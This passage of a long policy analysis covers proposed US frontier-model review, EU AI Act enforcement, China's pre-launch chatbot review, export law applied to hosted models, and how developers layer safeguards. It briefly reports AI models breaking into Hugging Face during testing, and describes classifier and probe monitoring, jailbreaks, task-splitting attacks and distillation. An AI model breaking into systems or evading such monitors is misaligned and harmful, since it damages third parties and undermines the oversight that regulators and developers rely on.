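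Any of these systems would need staff who can test frontier models. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises that bill on related grounds. Supporters respond that CAISI has already completed more than 40 evaluations and that a properly equipped centre would be cheap by federal standards. Rasser cites an estimate of about $84 million a year, which he compares to the price of a single F-35 fighter.

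The government has to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers, so money alone would not solve the problem. Rasser proposes letting the agency pay above normal civil service rates and borrow staff from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories. The shortage is most serious for the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside every covered company.

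### Constitutional and administrative obstacles

A developer could challenge an approval rule under the First Amendment. A law that requires official permission to speak is a prior restraint, which the Supreme Court presumes to be unconstitutional. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would harm national security.

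The Supreme Court has not decided whether releasing an AI model is speech, and lower court rulings offer support for both answers. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel held that encryption source code was protected expression and that the government's licensing rules for exporting it were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but let the government restrict what it does when a computer runs it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

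*Corley* is the most useful precedent for supporters of a blocking power, because a test of whether a model can break into a power grid measures what the model can do, not the opinions it expresses. A rule that let officials consider a model's political answers would be much harder to defend. A company that publishes weights probably has a better free speech claim than one that sells hosted access, since publishing weights is closer to publishing source code.

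Congress could also reduce the risk through its choice of procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film-licensing board had to decide quickly, go to court itself to ban a film, and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue is structured much the same way. The MONITOR Act would need such protections more than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would, because its approval requirement would hold back harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

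A statute would give officials a stronger position in administrative law than they had in June. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that this doctrine was central when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, raised it in a lawsuit against the June order. Congress could meet the objection by granting the power expressly. It would still have to define terms such as "catastrophic risk" carefully, because under *Loper Bright* (2024) judges interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency.

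Private evaluators raise a separate difficulty because Congress may not give government power to a private body without supervision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private administrator for a telephone subsidy programme because the federal agency kept final authority. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, a verification organisation could therefore examine a model and report on it, but a government official should decide whether to block it. The developer could then challenge the official's decision in court.

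## How the European Union and China enforce limits on models

The European Union already has much of what the American bills would create. Its Artificial Intelligence Act sets published duties for the developers of the most capable models, and a regulator concerned mainly with large-scale harm can test those models and request their withdrawal. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023. In practice, Chinese officials review a service before it launches, looking mainly at what the chatbot will say.

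### Which models the EU treats as a systemic risk

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact.

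Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, contains the current rules. The act presumes that a model is in the stricter category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, so the Commission can adjust the threshold without a new act.

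A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their training runs in advance, so officials may hear of a model well before its release. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, but the Commission decides.

Open-weight models can also fall into the EU AI Act's stricter category for models with systemic risk. The act exempts many openly released models from some paperwork, but not those in this category. The US review framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

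### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four further duties:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the regulator without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

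Article 55 does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, and it does not define how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. A developer that signs its safety chapter writes a safety framework, much like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The framework must state in advance what level of risk the company will accept. For each new model, the company also sends a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

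The Code turns a company's own policy into evidence of legal compliance. The company still chooses many of its thresholds, but it must justify them to a regulator and cannot leave out a major danger. For example, Anthropic's published policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the Code requires Anthropic to assess that risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Most of the relevant developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the same legal duties by other adequate means. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they create no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still find fault with a developer that followed the Code.

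### From a question to a recall

The AI Office usually begins with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". If talks are not enough, officials have five formal steps:

1. **Request for information.** Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, officials can demand a developer's documentation and anything else they need to assess compliance. They must give a reason and a deadline.
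2. **Evaluation.** Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an API, or even to source code.
3. **Request for measures.** *Article 93* lets the Commission request better safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
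4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The Commission can request any of these under the same article.
5. **Fine.** *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Officials do not always have to follow the steps in order. A misleading answer to a request for information can lead directly to a fine. As Article 93 is worded, only a request for better safeguards requires an earlier evaluation. The Commission may request a withdrawal where "necessary and appropriate", although the general EU principle of proportionality would make such a request hard to defend without strong evidence.

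A developer that ignored a recall request would face a fine but not the criminal penalties that Lutnick threatened in June. A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million, far more than California's SB 53 allows per violation.

Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Companies can also ask the EU courts to annul other binding Commission decisions, but suing does not automatically suspend the decision. A developer that lost access to the European market might therefore remain shut out for much of the case unless a judge granted interim relief.

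These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. The duties themselves had already applied for a year. EUbusiness notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This grace period does not cover models released in 2026.

The EU amended the act just before enforcement began, through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the powers in Articles 91 to 93 or the fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had pointed out during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect the powers or the fines. The package also widened the AI Office's authority to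 cover most AI products that a developer or its sister companies build on the developer's own models.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative but says the requests show that officials now expect companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

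The summer's break-ins soon became the main test of the EU's rules. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays a complaint from Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. He said the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The Code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. If Benifei was right, the reporting duty did not work as intended, although the Commission had no power to enforce it in July.

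On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how model use is monitored. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which first reported the story, found that officials considered the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

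*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the incidents. Article 55 supports the view that it does, because it mentions risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. A company could reply that the act regulates models placed on the EU market, so its duties had not begun for a model it was still testing. The answer may depend on which versions were on sale in Europe, and the Commission declined to discuss this in September.

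On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026) relays in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the cases could open in December, although the decision might slip to January. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not announced a formal evaluation, a request for measures or a fine under these rules.

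More than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the EU was still on the first formal step. This is slower than the 90-minute deadline Anthropic received in June, but the companies have had a chance to answer and know which law applies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.

Understaffing may explain part of the delay. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission can also draw on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

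### China's review before launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government agencies issued in July 2023, effective 15 August. A company offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

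The company does the first assessment itself or hires an outside firm. It sends the results, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and a description of its training data to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The provincial office examines the application and can test the service. The national CAC makes the final decision.

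China's rules formally require a filing rather than a licence. An April 2023 draft would have required an assessment before launch, but the agencies dropped the word "before" from the final text. In practice, companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to complete the filing before they open a service to the public. China therefore has a form of de facto licensing, with a much clearer legal basis than the American one.

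China's technical criteria are public and unusually exact. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Without the limit on refusing harmless questions, a company could pass by blocking every sensitive subject. Developers also have to sample their training data and discard any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful material. A national standard with the same general approach took effect in November 2025.

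China's published pass marks have not made the outcome predictable. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers for advice and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

An operator without a filing can be ordered to correct the problem or suspend the service, and can face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. In June 2025, it said the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign also targeted face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, not only unfiled services, so the total does not show how many operators had skipped the review.

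By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing, and by the end of 2025 more than 700 had. Smaller businesses that build on an approved model can use a simpler local registration.

### Content control and safety testing

Most of China's review concerns content. The first group of risks in the 2024 document covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging national unity, along with violent and obscene material. Other groups cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

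Some of these tests, such as checking whether a medical chatbot invents treatments, protect users in ways that a European regulator would recognise. But the list includes no test of whether a model can find and combine unknown software flaws, help someone make a pathogen, or escape from a test environment. The 2024 document urged developers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in cyberattacks and weapons development, but it set no pass mark for any of these. A completed filing is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot avoids forbidden political subjects but weak evidence that it would be safe if a hacker used it.

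The Chinese government may soon close some of this gap. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Standards for training and internal testing would cover risks that a review of public services misses. Their effect will depend on whether they include tests of dangerous abilities and whether they bind developers, since the current national standard is formally only a recommendation.

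### How the two systems compare

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Developers notify officials early but may release without consent; officials can intervene afterwards | Officials in practice review a service before its public launch |
| Evidence | The developer's risk assessments and incident reports, plus official tests if needed | The developer's answers to set questions and samples of its training data, plus official tests |
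| Published criteria | Duties and Code are public; developers set many of their own thresholds | Risks and pass marks are public; officials' own questions are not |
| Appeal | A hearing before any fine, then the EU courts | General rights to administrative review and to sue, but no special appeal |
| Sanction | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Orders to correct or suspend a service; penalties under other laws |

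The EU protects developers better against arbitrary decisions, while China gives its officials more control over a model's launch. Neither system closely resembles the June 12 order, which was not based on a published standard. In China, a developer can at least read the criteria before it applies, even if officials add their own questions.

### Does binding review stop development?

China's AI industry has kept growing and improving under compulsory review, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this claim. The CAC cleared more than 400 services in 2025, and in January of that year DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones.

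Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, although it spent part of that time waiting for the rules themselves. The CAC lists the services it approves but not those it rejects, so the totals cannot show how many companies gave up or how much better Chinese models might have been without the review.

The rules also don't cover most development, because they exempt companies and researchers who build models without offering a service to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train a model and use it internally without a filing, and can probably publish the weights too. A law that required approval before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act might, would affect research much more directly, and China's experience provides little evidence of how much such a law would hinder it.

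Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the largest models to document them and assess their risks. These duties have not stopped developers from producing more capable models. But the EU does not require approval before release, so its experience cannot show how much such a requirement would slow developers down. It is also too early to judge how they would respond to a recall or a large fine.

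Rules can reduce access in one region without stopping development elsewhere. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold a forthcoming multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its main concern was data protection law, not the AI Act. Meta kept developing the model and released it in other countries that September.

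## Does US export law reach the use of a hosted model?

The European Union and China wrote rules specifically for AI, but the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress designed that law mainly for goods, software and technical data that pass from one party to another. Users of a hosted model receive its answers, while the model stays on the provider's servers. No court is known to have decided whether this counts as an export. The regulations and the department's past advice suggest that it usually does not. A company that sued could still lose, because Congress has left judges little room to review export controls.

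### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. A company needs a licence only if the regulations cover the item and the company is exporting it.

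An item can be a physical good, software or technology. "Technology" here means only the information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the instructions for manufacturing a chip.

Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner is an export. The rules also cover sending it from one foreign country to another and transferring it within a foreign country. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the term covers a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa but not a Canadian colleague with a green card.

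Most licence requirements are in published rules, but an is-informed letter binds a single company and takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. A public rule often follows.

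BIS can act this quickly because it can skip the usual steps. The act allows it to change its rules without first asking for public comment, as it did in November when it extended the suspension of some other controls (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

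### The two grounds for the June 12 order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two provisions in his letter to Anthropic. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets the department place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* calls this the provision's first use against a commercially available AI model.

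The statute lists informing a person of a licence requirement as one kind of interim control, so Lutnick could use a letter. But the power applies to technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, what allowed the department to bypass it.

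Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. He was describing is-informed letters in general, so his answer does not explain how Fable and Mythos became identified technologies under this statute.

Lutnick's other ground was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), a regulation on military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item under the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence user in certain countries will get it. These countries include China, Russia and Venezuela, but not Canada or the United Kingdom. Lutnick nevertheless required a licence for every foreign person. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

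The regulation also covers diversion, in which an item reaches a forbidden user through someone else. The government could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer might use Fable through an account in Toronto. That risk would justify controls on suspicious accounts in friendly countries, but it is a poor reason to cut off Anthropic's own engineers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the order also cut off AISI, which was testing the models for the British government at the time.

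The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using that concern to justify requiring licences for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with the company. If the report is right, the concern fits the military-intelligence regulation much better than Amazon's jailbreak does, but it still wouldn't explain a worldwide ban.

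Both provisions let the department require a licence for an export, reexport or transfer. Neither makes using a hosted model one of these, so the order depends on the existing meanings of those terms.

### One prompt from a Canadian employee

Suppose a Canadian programmer at an American software firm, working either in Toronto or on a visa in Seattle, asks Fable 5 to fix a bug in a billing program. The prompt goes to a server in the United States, and the model's answer appears on the programmer's screen.

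If the controlled item is the model's weights, nothing has been exported in either case, because the weights never leave the server. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. A control on them would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them and to any copy the company sends to a data centre abroad, but it would not affect ordinary users.

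If the controlled item is the answer, the programmer has received it, and whether that requires a licence depends on the content. Working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might require one, but repaired billing code would not, because nobody needs it to build or use a controlled item. Anthropic could comply by blocking dangerous answers, which is what Fable's safety classifiers are for, and Fable could stay online if they worked well enough.

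On the broadest reading, access to the model is itself the export. The programmer would then need a licence to ask the model anything, even about billing software, in either city. It is the only reading that supports a ban on all foreign use, and Anthropic acted as though this reading was correct.

| What is exported | Programmer in Toronto | Programmer in Seattle | What the government could restrict |
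|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No export | No deemed export | Copies sent abroad and foreign staff who handle the weights |
| The answer | An export that needs a licence only if the answer is controlled technology | A deemed export on the same condition | Dangerous answers |
| Access to the model | An export, whatever the question | A deemed export, whatever the question | All foreign use |

The letter may not have prohibited hosted use. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, argued that using a model through a chatbot or an API is not an export. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports his view that the letter was so badly drafted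 that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Anthropic could have kept Fable online on this theory, but it would have risked criminal penalties if a court disagreed.

### Why hosted use has not counted as an export

BIS gave companies good reason to think that export law did not cover remote use. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. BIS can change its position, but Anthropic had no warning that it had done so.

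BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Even "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Harvard Law Review observes that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. This is probably the best argument against the order as it applied to foreigners inside the United States, since a deemed export requires a release.

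The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. An American company can give a foreign employee in Seattle a working copy of a program without making a deemed export, even though a skilled person might reconstruct parts of the source code from it. A Fable user gets much less than a working copy. However, this exclusion does not cover the programmer in Toronto, because sending software abroad in any form can be an ordinary export.

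The exception for published software is less convincing here. The regulations do not apply to software made widely available to the public, and Harvard Law Review describes this as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid them. But Anthropic let the public use Fable without giving out copies of it. The company would struggle to argue both that users never received the model and that it had published the model to them. Mythos 5 was never public. The exception fits open-weight models much better, so export law is probably weakest against those models, which nobody can recall after release.

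Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to items under its rules. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter.

Two weeks after the order, members of both parties introduced another bill on the same assumption. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that the sponsors thought existing controls covered the sale of advanced chips but not, adequately, their remote use. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, complained that China could get around the rules by "simply renting what they can't buy". Such bills are useful but limited evidence of a gap in the law, since legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

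A later Commerce Department rule is better evidence of how the department views remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop companies based in China and certain other countries from renting large amounts of computing power abroad. It requires licences for the chips in the data centres that serve these companies. If renting a distant computer were itself an export, the bureau could have regulated the rental directly. It may have had practical reasons for controlling the chips, which are easier to track, but the rule is consistent with its old view that remote access alone is not an export.

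The November rule also formally repealed the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the classification for AI model weights among the provisions the November rule removed. That classification was still in the regulations when Lutnick sent his letter, but he did not cite it. Some commentators had written in June as though it had already been removed.

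### What the government could argue

The government's best textual argument is that some of a hosted model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein raises this possibility because the regulations define technology so broadly. The argument does not depend on whether anyone has released the model, since the provider plainly sends each answer to the user.

Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models without mentioning their answers or specifying which controlled items those answers might help someone build. The department could fix this by rewriting the letter. The journal also argues that answers the model has not yet written are only potential access. This objection seems less persuasive, because every licence requirement concerns exports that have not happened yet. A greater difficulty is that most answers are harmless, so to ban them all, the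 government would have to show that Anthropic could not reliably separate out the dangerous ones.

Another argument relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, access begins to resemble a transfer of the model. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities, and a government lawyer would quote those warnings. The Harvard Law Review replies that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though people can reverse-engineer it. Distillation also takes far more questions than a programmer would ask about a billing program, so it is a better reason to limit heavy or suspicious use than to ban every foreign user.

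The government's position would be stronger in court than these arguments suggest. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually ask judges to overturn an agency's action. A challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but the second claim is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against a Chinese textile company that BIS had blacklisted over alleged forced labour. The company had to show that BIS had plainly violated the statute, and offering a better reading of it was not enough.

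Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, although Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon has had mixed results. In August, a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The next month, a divided appeals court panel in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security reasons for excluding Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). These rulings concern military purchasing and do not interpret export law, but they suggest that a challenger might do worse in Washington than in California.

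On the text alone, the critics of a ban on all foreign use have the better case. Their chances would be much less certain under the stricter test for a plain violation. Their best arguments are probably that the department treated access as a "release" when no technology was released, and that it skipped the process for identifying emerging technologies. Both rest on specific legal requirements, and a judge could accept them without second-guessing the government about the danger.

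### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

The first known challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software to help lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It sued the US government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the order. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from some government controls. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary injunction. The company called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not recover the ground it lost to competitors during a suspension.

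To sue in federal court, Legion needed standing, which meant showing that the order had caused it a real injury that a ruling could remedy. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which was integral to the company's platform.

The government could have replied that it had restricted only foreign persons and that Anthropic had chosen to cut off everyone else. Legion had a good answer, because its software team included Canadians working from Canada, and the order covered them directly if hosted use counts as an export. A customer with only American staff would have had a weaker case, although it could have argued that officials should have foreseen a complete shutdown.

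Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. No ruling on Legion's claims is publicly known. Once the models were available again, Legion no longer needed the order cancelled, and a federal court normally dismisses a case as moot when it can no longer give the plaintiff any practical help.

Legion could argue that the dispute was still live. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and argued that this ended his lawsuit. The Supreme Court disagreed because officials had not shown that they would keep him off it. Lutnick had expressly kept the option of restricting Anthropic's models again. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. But a judge might still find the risk that a future order would affect a model Legion depended on too speculative.

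Anthropic, which received the letter, would have had the clearest standing to sue. It negotiated instead, which got its models back in less than three weeks. A lawsuit could have taken much longer and antagonised the officials whose approval the company needed. Another developer in the same position would have similar reasons not to sue, so the legal question could stay open even if the government uses this power repeatedly.

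### What remains undecided, and what other powers exist

The Commerce Department has not publicly withdrawn its broad reading. When Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5 on 26 June, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports, "including deemed exports", to approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that his letter of 30 June used similar language for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June executive order.

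Mayer Brown warns that if remote access is an export, as the bureau says, the same reasoning could cover many other cloud products with foreign users, particularly security tools that find software flaws. A narrower reading is that officials were concerned only with the models' offensive abilities. They have not said which reading they accept.

The Commerce Department could add AI models to its published control list. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category called 0Y521, which would let the department set common technical thresholds for all developers. This would be fairer than a private letter to one company and would settle whether a model is a controlled item, but not whether using the model remotely is an export.

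The Treasury Department's sanctions powers cover services more clearly. Its sanctions on Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act already restrict some cloud services. But that act protects informational materials, so Treasury would face the argument that Legion made about Fable's answers. According to Harvard Law Review, a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology is a poor fit, because Trump designed it to control technology entering the United States and aimed it at foreign adversaries, not at users in every country.

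The Remote Access Security Act would most directly address the gap in export law. Even under the Act, the bureau would have to show that the model was an item under its rules and have a valid reason to require a licence from a Canadian. The military-intelligence regulation does not obviously provide such a reason.

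## Who can tell whether a model's safeguards are good enough?

Even if a court accepted the Commerce Department's broad reading of export law, someone would still have to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. No known safeguard stops every attack, so the judgement depends on how much effort an attack takes and what the attacker gains. Most of the evidence on both comes from the company that wants to sell the model.

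### How the layers work

Developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The first is refusal training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited hacking requests even when the user disguises their purpose.

Classifiers check what gets past that training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage check. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while working on a request. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained its classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

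OpenAI's classifiers can pause a higher-risk answer from GPT-5.6 partway through while a larger model checks the whole conversation, and can withhold the answer if it breaks the rules.

Anthropic's own apps automatically switch to Opus 4.8 after a block. Software that calls Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal instead, unless the customer has set up a fallback, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. A fallback makes a mistaken block less annoying and limits an attacker to what the weaker model can do.

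A patient attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless, and account review is meant to catch this. OpenAI's reviewers look across a customer's conversations for persistent misuse, which can resemble legitimate security work in any single message. Anthropic announced in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log every instance of human access to the data and not to train new models on it.

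### The cost of a wider safety margin

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers use to sort cybersecurity requests. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and staging authorised break-ins, both of which security professionals do every day. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

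Anthropic aims to block the first two categories on Fable 5. It also blocks much of the third and accidentally some of the fourth, because it set the classifiers to stop requests that are probably harmless but look a little like dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and gave Fable 5 a much larger one than it gave any earlier model.

The table shows why the size of the margin matters. All its numbers are invented. It assumes 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

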